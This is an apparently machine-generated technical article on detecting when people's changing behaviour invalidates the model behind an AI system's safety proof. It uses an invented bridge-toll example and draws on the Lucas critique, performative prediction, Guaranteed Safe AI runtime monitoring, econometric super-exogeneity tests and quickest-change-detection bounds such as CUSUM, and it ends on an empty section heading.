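# Detecting in deployment that human responses have invalidated a verified social model

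## Verified models of society and why people's responses can break them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it on aircraft controllers and medical software, and some AI researchers want the same standard for AI systems that act on society. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and if those include people, the description must cover how they respond to what the system does. A *verified social model* is a formal model of how people respond to a system, where someone has proved the system safe assuming the model is accurate.

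People may later change their behaviour, sometimes because the system is affecting them. If the change makes an assumption the safety proof depends on false, the result is *invalidation*. The system keeps running as before, but the proof no longer applies. The practical problem is to notice this before serious harm follows.

### The conditional form of a safety proof

Verification proves that if the model's assumptions $M$ hold in the world, the system meets the safety requirement $S$, which is never to cross the safety limit. If $M$ is false, the proof doesn't establish whether $S$ holds. The system may have enough margin to stay safe, or it may cross the limit.

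An invented example makes this concrete. A city charges cars to cross a bridge, and an AI system resets the toll every 15 minutes. The safety requirement is that the queue never exceeds 500 cars, since a longer one would block a junction that ambulances use. The bridge carries 4,000 cars an hour. The verified social model contains two assumptions about drivers:

- with no toll, at most 5,000 cars an hour arrive;
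- each dollar of toll keeps away between 200 and 400 cars an hour.

The system may choose any toll while the queue is short, but it must charge the maximum of 6 dollars if it finds 250 or more cars at a reset.

The proof has two cases. If the queue is below 250 at a reset, arrivals exceed the bridge's capacity by at most 1,000 cars an hour, or 250 in a quarter of an hour, so the queue cannot pass 500 before the next reset. If the queue is already at 250 or more, the 6-dollar toll keeps away at least 1,200 cars an hour, so at most 3,800 arrive and the queue shrinks. A queue that starts within the limit therefore stays within it. The proof uses only the lower end of the range, 200 cars per dollar. The upper end protects the side roads by limiting how many cars the toll diverts onto them.

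Now suppose that each dollar of toll keeps away only 100 cars. Even at the maximum toll, 4,400 cars arrive each hour and 4,000 leave. The queue grows by 100 cars every 15 minutes, so a queue of 250 passes the limit in under 40 minutes. If each dollar keeps away 180 cars, the assumption is also false, but only 3,920 cars arrive each hour and the queue still shrinks. The proof covers neither case, but the queue passes the limit only in the first.

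Drivers' responses can leave the assumed range in many ways. Those with an easy alternative route may switch to it permanently in the first months. The remaining drivers respond little to price, so each additional dollar deters fewer cars. Colleagues share a car and split the toll, which reduces a $6 toll to $1.50 each for four people. Some drivers register their cars in an exempt category. Others park short of the toll point until the price drops and then arrive all at once. Over several years, the system's success may break the proof's other assumption, the peak of 5,000 cars an hour, because families who have learned that the bridge is reliably quick may move to cheaper houses on the far side.

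### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem half a century ago, in the models that governments used to choose policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), considered models of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \beta, e_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy, $e$ a random shock, and $\beta$ a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that summarise how households and firms behave. Anyone who uses such a model to compare policies assumes that $\beta$ stays put when the policy changes. Lucas argued that in general it does not. The numbers in $\beta$ come from people's decisions, people decide in the light of what they expect, and a new policy gives them something new to expect. So $\beta$ is really a function $\beta(\lambda)$ of the policy rule $\lambda$. One of his cases is the trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers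 who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. Data from a period of steady average inflation will show what looks like a stable relation between the two. But if a government tries to exploit it by raising average inflation, suppliers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

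Lucas's complaint was that the true relation before a policy change differs from the true relation after it, so better estimation would not have helped. Forecasters in his day kept their models accurate by adjusting them to recent errors, and he held that their success was no evidence about the long-run effects of a new policy. He expected most adaptation to be slow, but thought an openly temporary income-tax surcharge would change people's spending habits at once. He advised governing by announced and well-understood rules, since outsiders can predict how people will respond only when both share a view of what the policy is. In the toll system, drivers who know the rule respond more predictably, but they also know exactly when to wait for a quarter-hour with a lower toll.

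### Performative prediction

Machine learning has its own account of the problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict, and traffic forecasts that alter traffic are among their examples. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use: deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The quantity to keep small is then the *performative risk*,

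$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)],$$

the average loss $\ell$ of the model on the data that its own deployment brings about. The usual response to shifting data is to retrain, which shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this chase can end. If the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data, repeated retraining converges on a model that is optimal for the data it induces. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

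That result is encouraging, but it supports a safety proof less than it might seem to. It assumes that the map $\mathcal{D}$ does not change over time, so deploying the same model in January and in June must produce the same data. Drivers, however, keep learning for months under an unchanged toll rule. Stability is also defined by prediction error rather than safety, and a model can very accurately predict a queue of 700 cars. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out that a model that is no longer the best one stays in use between retrainings.

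The feedback can also be hard to see. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes self-negating loops, in which a forecast prompts an action that prevents the outcome. For example, a hospital follows up with the patients a model predicts will return, and as a result they do not return. The toll system does the same when it predicts a queue and raises the price. A short queue is then weak evidence that the model of drivers is right, since it may be short because the system now charges more than it used to. Some of the drift in drivers' behaviour would also have happened without the system, for instance because fuel became cheaper.

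### What Guaranteed Safe AI proposes for a wrong model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known programme for proving AI systems safe relative to a model of the world. The programme requires three components: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In the toll example, the world model consists of the bridge's capacity and the two assumptions about drivers, the safety specification is the limit of 500 cars, and the verifier is the two-case proof. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that such a world model has to include human society, because AI's unforeseen consequences affect society as much as the physical world.

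Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model should instead define a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification against every member of the set. The range of 200 to 400 cars per dollar is a simple set of this kind. A wider set makes the proof harder to invalidate, but if the range reached down to 50 cars per dollar, the city would need a maximum toll of more than 20 dollars to keep the same guarantee. No toll is high enough for drivers who ignore price, so the designers have to rule some behaviour out, and the proof then depends on people not behaving that way.

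The paper acknowledges that the model may fail. In its example, a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, but human drivers then get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so the earlier safety assessment may no longer hold. The paper also calculates that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy with a proof covering $n$ steps meets its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If each step is a day and $\epsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, that lower bound is 97% over 30 days and 69% over a year. But it is hard to see where a trustworthy $\epsilon$ would come from for a population that is still adapting.

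Dalrymple and colleagues propose three precautions. The first is to monitor the system at runtime for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to disable the system if they appear. Because disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, the second is a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state, similar to what control engineers call the Simplex pattern. In their driving example, the backup has to meet a less demanding specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The third is to deploy the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

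These proposals are sensible, but they take up only a few paragraphs of a long paper, and it does not work out how the monitor would recognise a wrong model or how quickly. Re-verifying the same toll rule against the same model of drivers will give the same result, however much the drivers have changed. Re-verification adds safety only if somebody first updates the model with evidence about current behaviour, so it depends on solving the same detection problem as the monitor.

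### How far monitoring and renewal have come

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based on a snapshot from before deployment is poorly suited to changing environments, and that developers should tie each safety claim to the assumptions under which its evidence holds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists runtime assurance among its principles and calls for monitoring that does not rely on an AI agent's own reports. It focuses mainly, however, on agents that drift from the state in which their developers validated them. The toll software could pass a check for such drift because it was still identical to the version the city approved, even though drivers had changed their behavior.

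In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works on the safety of learned world models, most of them concerned with robots, vehicles and simulated control tasks. Detection has some direct support. They cite controlled experiments, some on physical equipment, in which Fabian Domberg and Georg Schildbach compared a model's predictions with what happened next and used the discrepancy to detect anomalies. But a large discrepancy can come from a wrong model, a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack, and researchers can't tell which from its size. Wang and colleagues describe the direct evidence on automatic re-certification of systems that keep updating as sparse. Most studies they examined test a single detector, a single switch of controller or a single release, and long-run evidence is scarce. They also warn against applying results on coordination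 among robots to settings with people without explicit assumptions about human behaviour.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), another review, describes promising work that links operational monitoring to certification, so that a change in conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of the validation of AI agents, finds that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards but do not connect requirements, simulation and runtime evidence.

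A system might also repair its own model. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the social world of beliefs, goals and norms as one of four domains, and rank the ability to revise a model when its predictions fail as the highest of three levels of capability. But a revised model does not come with a new proof, and Wang and colleagues state that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe after the update.

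A deeper difficulty arises when the model cannot represent a change. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better-calibrated probabilities cannot reveal a hazard outside the possibilities the model considers. As a direction for research, they propose that systems check at runtime whether their critical assumptions still hold. The toll model, for example, assumes that drivers either pay or stay away, so it cannot represent drivers who wait by the roadside for the price to fall.

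The proof therefore leaves three questions unanswered for the city that runs the tolls. Can the city tell from the data it collects that drivers have left the range? How soon can it tell, given that the queue may pass its limit within the hour but a change in drivers' habits may take months to show? What should it do after an alarm, while the bridge is still full of cars?

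## What it means for human responses to invalidate a model

Whether drivers have left the assumed range depends on how they would respond to every toll the system might charge. But in each 15-minute period, the city observes only one toll and the number of cars that arrive at that toll. Most of the difficulty in defining and detecting invalidation comes from not observing how drivers would have responded to the other tolls.

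### A definition and three things that resemble it

Let $R_t(p)$ be the number of cars an hour that would arrive at time $t$ if the toll were $p$ dollars. The proof's assumptions pick out a set $\mathcal{M}$ of such response curves, and the proof establishes that the system is safe for every curve in the set. Invalidation happens at the change point $\tau$ if

$$R_t \in \mathcal{M} \ \text{ for } t < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad R_t \notin \mathcal{M} \ \text{ from } \tau \text{ onwards.}$$

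The set should contain only what the proof's steps need. The queue proof needs at most 5,000 cars an hour to arrive whatever the toll, and at most 3,800 at 6 dollars. How drivers respond to a 2-dollar toll is almost irrelevant to the queue limit.

Data can change without invalidating the model. Suppose fuel becomes cheaper. The peak without a toll rises from 4,300 cars an hour to 4,900, and each dollar of toll now keeps away 230 cars instead of 350. Tolls, queues and revenue all change, and any test that compares this spring with last spring will show a difference. But at a toll of 6 dollars, only 3,520 cars an hour arrive, so the proof still applies.

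Poor prediction is not enough to invalidate the model either, and the size of a prediction error is a bad guide to whether the proof still holds. The software that picks the everyday tolls might use a forecast of 300 cars per dollar, which the proof does not rely on, when the real figure is 210. At a 3-dollar toll, the forecast is then wrong by 270 cars every hour and the bridge is more crowded than planned, but the response is still inside the proved margin. If the real figure falls from 210 to 190, the hourly error grows by only 60 cars, yet with a peak of 5,000 the proof no longer applies.

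Finally, the model may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the designers took their lower limit of 200 cars per dollar from a survey, but drivers stayed away at a rate of only 150 cars per dollar from the first day. At the maximum toll, 4,100 cars arrive each hour, and a queue that starts at 250 cars passes its limit in two and a half hours. The city needs to stop the system just as urgently as after an invalidation. A detector must compare the data with the assumed lower limit to find this error, because drivers' behavior hasn't changed and comparing new data with old would show no difference.

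### Performative and intrinsic drift

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, give the formal distinction between drift that a system causes and drift that it does not. A stream of data drifts when the joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ differs between two steps:

$$P(X_{i-1}, Y_{i-1}) \neq P(X_i, Y_i).$$

They treat each of these distributions as itself a draw from a wider process $D$ over the set $\mathcal{P}$ of all possible distributions. If the changes come from sources other than the deployed model, the drift is intrinsic and $P(X_i, Y_i) \sim D(\mathcal{P})$. If the model induces them, the drift is performative, and the next distribution depends on the parameters $\theta_i$ of the model now in use:

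$$P(X_{i+1}, Y_{i+1}) \sim D(\mathcal{P} \mid \theta_i).$$

Cheaper fuel causes intrinsic drift in the toll data, while drivers who register their cars as exempt to avoid the toll cause performative drift. Both can happen in the same month, and the second formula allows for that.

Performative drift is defined by comparison with a world in which the system was never switched on, and nobody has data from that world. Suppose the response to a bridge toll falls over the winter from 300 cars per dollar to 220. Fuel may have become cheaper, so that drivers care less about a few dollars, or drivers may have learned that the toll keeps the bridge clear and stopped looking for alternatives. If the response fell at the same pace in both cases, the city's records of tolls and arrivals would be identical, and an ordinary drift detector would raise its alarm on the same day. Outside evidence, such as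 fuel prices or the number of new exemptions, sometimes helps to tell the cases apart. A neighbouring bridge without a toll doesn't show what would happen without the system, because the toll diverts cars onto it. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that ordinary detectors cannot separate the two kinds of drift, and their own method deliberately varies the predictions.

Fybish and Susnjak divide performative drift further into covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, and concept shift, where that relation changes. A covariate shift alone can invalidate the model behind a proof about how people respond. Suppose that each dollar of toll keeps away 8% of shoppers and 2% of commuters, and that 2,500 of each would cross if there were no toll. The total response is 250 cars per dollar. If the mix becomes 1,500 shoppers and 3,500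 commuters, the response falls to 190, which is below the limit, although no individual driver responds differently. The toll proof is about the total, so this counts as invalidation.

### When the cause matters

The right remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the response has fallen to 150 cars per dollar. If cheap fuel is the cause, the city can raise the maximum toll to 8 dollars, which again keeps away 1,200 cars, and prove the new rule safe. That proof should last until outside conditions change again. If exemptions are the cause, an 8-dollar toll gives more drivers a reason to apply for one. The response might then fall again, to 120 cars per dollar, and 4,040 cars an hour would arrive at a bridge that carries 4,000. The city would do better to close the exemption, or to prove safety against a model in which the response depends on the toll rule. The city also can't count on undoing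 performative drift by switching the system off, since families who moved house because of the bridge will not move back immediately.

The cause does not matter for the decision to stop relying on the proof. At 150 cars per dollar and a toll of 6 dollars, the queue grows by 25 cars every quarter of an hour, whether the cause is fuel or exemptions. Finding the cause takes longer than detecting that the model is invalid and may need an experiment, so waiting for it delays the decision unnecessarily.

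### Good predictions from an invalid model

A model can lose its validity and still predict accurately. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a hospital patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies, as predicted. Such a model's record may look excellent, but it contains no evidence about what would have happened to those patients under treatment, which is what the doctors most needed to know.

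Repeated retraining can settle on a model of this kind. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it induces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

A performatively optimal model instead minimises the performative risk, so its risk is never higher than a stable model's and may be much lower. But a stable model fits the data that its own deployment produces as well as any other model could, so retraining does not change it and its error record does not show that a better model exists.

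The toll system can confirm its own model in a similar way. Suppose it charges 6 dollars at eight o'clock every weekday because it expects heavy traffic then. Its model, $5{,}000 - 200p$, predicts 3,800 cars an hour, and that is how many arrive. Meanwhile, new families have settled across the river, and the true curve has become $5{,}600 - 300p$. This also gives 3,800 at 6 dollars, so the forecast error is zero every morning. Now suppose that one morning the system finds 240 cars in the queue at a reset, just below the level at which it must charge the maximum, and drops the toll to zero. Cars arrive at 5,600 an hour, and the queue grows by 400 in 15 minutes, to 640. The model had been invalid for months, but comparing forecasts with arrivals could not have revealed this, because the system made every comparison at the same toll.

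### Changes under actions the system does not take

The opposite case is a change that affects only tolls the system is not charging. Suppose the system usually charges between 1 and 3 dollars and has not found 250 cars at a reset for a year. During that year, several large employers start refunding any part of a toll above 4 dollars. The maximum toll of 6 dollars now deters no more cars than a 4-dollar toll. If each dollar up to 4 keeps away 200 cars, 4,200 an hour would arrive at the maximum toll instead of 3,800.

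Under the definition above, the employers' change of policy invalidated the model on the day they made it, but nothing in the city's data changes then or for months afterwards. Then a lorry breaks down, 250 cars build up, and the system charges 6 dollars as the proof requires. The queue keeps growing by 50 cars every 15 minutes and passes the limit after an hour and a quarter.

If the employers instead refunded only the part of a toll above 8 dollars, the proof would be unaffected, because the system cannot charge that much in any state. The refunds would start to matter if engineers later raised the maximum toll to 10 dollars. A changed response to an action can matter even if the policy would take that action only rarely, but not if it never would. The queue proof relies on how drivers respond at 6 dollars, and safety depends most on that response. The better the system runs, the less often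 it needs to charge 6 dollars, so monitoring gives the city less evidence about how drivers respond at that price.

### Super-exogeneity

Econometricians have studied a closely related property since the 1980s, because they wanted to know when an estimated relation would survive a change of policy. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard called it super-exogeneity in *Exogeneity* (1983). Let $y_t$ be arrivals and $z_t$ the toll. Their joint distribution, given the past, splits into two parts:

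$$D(y_t, z_t \mid \text{past}) = D(y_t \mid z_t, \text{past};\, \phi_1)\; D(z_t \mid \text{past};\, \phi_2).$$

The numbers in $\phi_1$ describe how drivers respond to the toll, and those in $\phi_2$ describe how the system sets it. The toll is weakly exogenous if $\phi_1$ contains everything the analyst wants to know and the two sets of numbers can vary freely of each other. An analyst can then study drivers without modelling the toll rule. Super-exogeneity adds that $\phi_1$ stays put when policy changes:

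$$\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \phi_2'} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \phi_2 \text{ in a stated class of policies.}$$

Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, point out that no process is invariant to every change, so the analyst has to specify which changes it should be invariant to. For the toll system, these could be changes to any rule with a maximum toll of 6 dollars.

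For linear relations, Engle and Hendry worked out in 1993 what this requires. The coefficient in a regression of $y$ on $z$ has to be constant over time. It has to equal the coefficient that governs people's decisions. The parameters of the relation must not move when the policy moves, and the variance of the unexplained part has to be constant too. The second condition is the one that Lucas's argument threatens, because people often act on the policy they expect. If $m_t$ is the toll that drivers expect, $\beta$ their response to it, and $\gamma$ their response to a surprise at the toll point, then (leaving out lagged terms)

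$$\mathbb{E}[y_t \mid z_t] = \mu + (\beta - \gamma)\, m_t + \gamma z_t.$$

Suppose that 5,000 cars would come if drivers expected no toll and paid none. Each dollar of toll that drivers expect keeps 250 cars away, but each dollar above what they expect keeps away only 50, because most people decide the night before. While drivers expect 3 dollars, a regression of the number of cars on the posted toll $z$ gives $4{,}400 - 50z$. If a new rule leads them to expect 4 dollars, the regression gives $4{,}200 - 50z$. The estimated relation has changed even though drivers decide the same way as before.

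Super-exogeneity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety proof to be valid. A new toll rule might lower the response from 350 cars per dollar to 300, which violates super-exogeneity, but the proof still holds. Cheap fuel might push the response below 200 and invalidate the proof even though the toll is super-exogenous, because super-exogeneity rules out only changes in the response that follow from policy. It also doesn't rule out changes that happen because drivers keep learning for months under the same rule.

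The usual test looks for breaks in the policy equation and the response equation. If only the policy equation breaks, the analyst concludes that policy changes do not alter the response equation. The econometrician Bruce Hansen describes constant parameters within the sample as a necessary condition for super-exogeneity. They are not sufficient, because they may have stayed constant only because policy did.

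### How often the test misses a real effect

By the 1990s economists had run this test many times and had almost always found that the response was stable, even though most of them accepted Lucas's argument. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used simulations to examine whether the test was at fault. The numbers below come from the earlier version of those simulations in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy* (1999).

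Lindé built an artificial economy in which households look ahead, so that a change in monetary policy changes their behaviour. He estimated a rule for the growth of the money supply under each of three chairmen of the US Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan. He then simulated 100 or 200 years of data in which one chairman's rule replaced another's without warning at the halfway point. He fitted the policy rule and a conventional equation for households' demand for money to each simulated history, and tested both for a break at the 5% significance level. In a second set of runs, he replaced the money-demand equation with one for consumption. He repeated this a million times for each pair of rules. The table shows how often the test wrongly accepted that households' behaviour was stable, among the runs in which it had correctly found that policy had changed.

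| Change of rule | Money demand, 100 years | Money demand, 200 years | Consumption, 100 years | Consumption, 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns to Volcker | 40% | 9% | 94% | 83% |
| Volcker to Greenspan | 37% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Greenspan to Volcker | 85% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Burns to Greenspan | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

The test almost always caught the change from Burns to Greenspan, but it missed most of the changes from Greenspan to Volcker even with 200 years of data. Lindé thought real studies had at most about 100 yearly observations. He also made the task easier than usual by putting the break in the middle of the sample, where it is easiest to find. He acknowledged that his fitted equations were simplified versions of the model's true ones, and he did not establish how much of the result was due to this. He argued that real researchers would make the same error because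 nobody knows the true equations.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's artificial economy matched real economic data poorly, that money-supply rules were hard to interpret for much of the period, and that the equations Lindé tested were no longer of much interest. He instead simulated an economy estimated on US data, with 120 quarters under one interest-rate rule taken from published studies and 120 under the next. Across 5,000 samples for each combination of economy and rules, a standard test for a break rejected stability in a median of 6% of cases, about as often as a test at the 5% level would if nothing had changed. Rudebusch attributed the low rejection rate to the estimated coefficients moving only slightly, even though people's behaviour did shift. He noted, however, that the result depended heavily on how sensitive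 the economy was to interest rates.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the test itself is at fault. The usual versions assume that the random part of the data is equally variable before and after the break. In their simulated economy, a firmer policy against inflation changed people's behaviour but also made output and inflation much less volatile, which hid the change in behaviour. The uncorrected test found the break at most 10% of the time. Correcting for the change in volatility made it find the break about five times as often, although its power for the output equation was still poor. The correction helped much less when they simulated a milder policy change, so it is not a general solution. When they applied it to real US data, it overturned the earlier finding of stability. They also confirmed Lindé's finding that small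 samples weaken the test.

These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for a safety proof. If Rudebusch is right about some population, its response changes only a little when policy changes, and a generous margin may cover the difference. If Lindé or Lubik and Surico are right, the response could have left the range despite a long record of passed tests.

Some changes are hard to detect because they leave long-run averages the same. Hendry and Santos simulated a system of two variables and drastically changed every coefficient for the last quarter of 100 observations, while keeping the long-run averages the same. The test detected this less than 15% of the time. When they instead shifted only the intercepts, by a much smaller amount, it detected the change almost always, even if the shift lasted a single period. In an earlier simulation in *Forecast Failure, Expectations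 Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking two variables. The test found the break less than 25% of the time, although advice based on the fitted model would have been misleading.

Hendry is sceptical of the Lucas critique. He argues that sensible people who cannot out-forecast a simple rule of thumb will use it, and such rules do not usually change with policy. A driver who expects tomorrow's toll to be the same as today's is using such a rule. Hendry also cites the lack of empirical support for the critique, but that is weak evidence because his own simulated tests were poor at detecting the relevant kind of change.

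A similar hidden change could occur in the toll system. At an average peak toll of 3 dollars, the curves $5{,}000 - 300p$ and $4{,}190 - 30p$ both give 4,100 cars an hour. If drivers' behaviour switched from the first curve to the second, average traffic would stay the same, but at a toll of 6 dollars 4,010 cars would still arrive each hour and the queue would never shrink. With about 35,000 tolls a year, the city has far more data than Lindé's economists, but a test of super-exogeneity compares behaviour under different policy rules, and the city may change its rule only once or twice in the system's life.

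## How fast a change in behaviour can be detected

The econometricians' tests check a complete record for a break. But a city that relies on a toll system has to decide every day, from the data so far, whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and its central result is a lower bound on the average delay of any detector with a given false alarm rate.

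### False alarms and two measures of delay

In the standard setting, independent observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time. They follow a distribution $f_0$ before the change point $\tau$ and $f_1$ from $\tau$ onwards. The observer knows $f_0$ and $f_1$ but not $\tau$. A detector is a *stopping time* $T$, a rule that decides after each observation whether to raise the alarm, using only the observations so far.

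A detector that always raises the alarm on the first day has no delay, but it is useless. The theory therefore requires an average run length of at least $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \geq \gamma,$$

where the subscript $\infty$ means that the change never comes.

The delay depends on when the change happens and on what the data looked like just before. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the worst case over both:

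$$\sup_{\tau}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[(T-\tau+1)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\tau-1}\big].$$

Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, took the worst case only over the change point and averaged over the earlier data, given that no alarm had yet sounded:

$$\sup_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[T-\tau+1 \mid T \geq \tau\big].$$

*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) showed that Lorden's and Pollak's measures rest on different assumptions about why the change happens. Pollak's assumes that the timing of the change has nothing to do with the observed data. Lorden's supposes the least helpful history possible, which can look too pessimistic, but it also covers changes that the data themselves trigger. For example, drivers see the same tolls and queues that the city records. A month of short queues may persuade them to stop looking for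 other routes, and after such a month a detector has accumulated no evidence of a change. Lorden's measure is therefore safer for performative drift. Moustakides also warned that simulations that place the change at an arbitrary time favour detectors designed for Pollak's narrower assumption.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM detector in 1954. It keeps a running total $W_n$ of the evidence for a change:

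$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The logarithm is positive when an observation is more likely after the change than before it, and negative otherwise. The detector raises the alarm when $W_n$ passes a threshold $b$.

Suppose the city's tolls vary enough within each day for it to make a daily estimate of how many cars each dollar keeps away. The true response is 220 cars per dollar, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 80. One day the true response falls to 180, below the limit of 200 that the proof depends on. This is a shift of 40 cars, or half a standard deviation. If $x$ is the shortfall of the day's estimate from 220, divided by 80, and the noise follows a normal distribution, the day's evidence is $0.5x - 0.125$. Six days might look like this:

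| Day | Estimate (cars per dollar) | Evidence | Running total $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | +0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 260 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 140 | +0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 100 | +0.625 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 240 | −0.250 | 0.750 |

An estimate of 200 lies halfway between the old response and the new one, so it adds nothing to the total. On day 2 the total would fall to −0.25, so CUSUM resets it to zero. Without the reset, years of normal data would build up a large negative total, and the evidence of a real change would first have to cancel it.

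Before the change, the evidence averages −0.125 a day, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards it averages +0.125 a day and the total climbs. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that a threshold of $\ln \gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$, which for $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days means a threshold of 6.9. A lower threshold of about 4.3 is enough here, according to calculations by Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*.

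The main alternative is the Shiryaev-Roberts detector, which uses the recursion

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

CUSUM scores only the most likely starting date for the change, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the evidence over all possible starting dates. Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest average delay when the change comes long after monitoring begins and the operators have restarted the detector after many false alarms. In the half-standard-deviation example with $\gamma = 1{,}000$, Moustakides and colleagues put its delay then at 27.4 periods, against 28.0 for CUSUM. In the worst case, CUSUM takes 30.6 periods and Shiryaev-Roberts 34.1. The choice matters more for very small shifts, but the city could use either for most purposes.

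### The lower bound and why it holds

How quickly evidence accumulates after a change depends on the information rate,

$$I = \int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx,$$

which is the average evidence per observation once the change has happened. Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, his worst-case delay cannot be much below

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

The statistician Tze Leung Lai later proved the same bound for Pollak's measure. More precisely, the smallest achievable delay is at least $(\ln\gamma / I)(1 + o(1))$, where the $o(1)$ term vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. CUSUM reaches the bound in this limit.

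In outline, the proof in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) divides time into blocks of $f$ periods, each a little shorter than $\ln\gamma / I$. If a detector runs for $\gamma$ periods on average before a false alarm, there must be at least one block in which its chance of a false alarm, given no earlier alarm, is at most $f/\gamma$. If the change happens at the start of that block, any data that would set off the alarm could also have occurred without a change, but less often by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio. Over $f$ periods the logarithm of this factor is typically about $f \times I$, which is less than $\ln\gamma$, so the factor is typically smaller than $\gamma$. If it is sufficiently smaller, the chance of an alarm within the block remains close to zero, and the delay is typically at least as long as the block.

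For example, suppose $I = 0.125$ and one false alarm is allowed in a million periods. In a quiet block of 55 periods, the chance of a false alarm is at most 55 in a million. A typical run of data after the change is about $e^{6.9}$, or 1,000, times as likely as it would have been before, which raises the chance of an alarm to only about 5%. A lucky run could provide much stronger evidence of the change, but such runs become rare as $\gamma$ and the blocks grow.

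Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay under Lorden's measure at every value of $\gamma$, not only in the limit the bound describes, provided its threshold gives an average run length of exactly $\gamma$. Under the standard assumptions, no other analysis of the same data can improve on CUSUM's worst-case delay. A more powerful AI model could reduce that delay only by finding better data or by predicting more accurately what the change will look like.

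The equivalent problem for Pollak's measure stayed open in general until Tajer solved it for every finite $\gamma$ in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026). Tajer described each detector by the probability that it has not yet raised an alarm after each possible history, which turns the search for the best detector into a linear optimisation problem. The resulting rules resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, but their thresholds and the weights they give to possible starting dates can vary over time. In one example with yes-or-no data and $\gamma = 2$, the best rule has a delay of 1.5 periods, against 2 for the best of the usual Shiryaev-Roberts family. With normal data and $\gamma = 10$, however, the computed gain over the best-tuned classical rule was at most about 2%, so the classical detectors leave little room for improvement, at least when the distributions are known.

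### A shift of half a standard deviation

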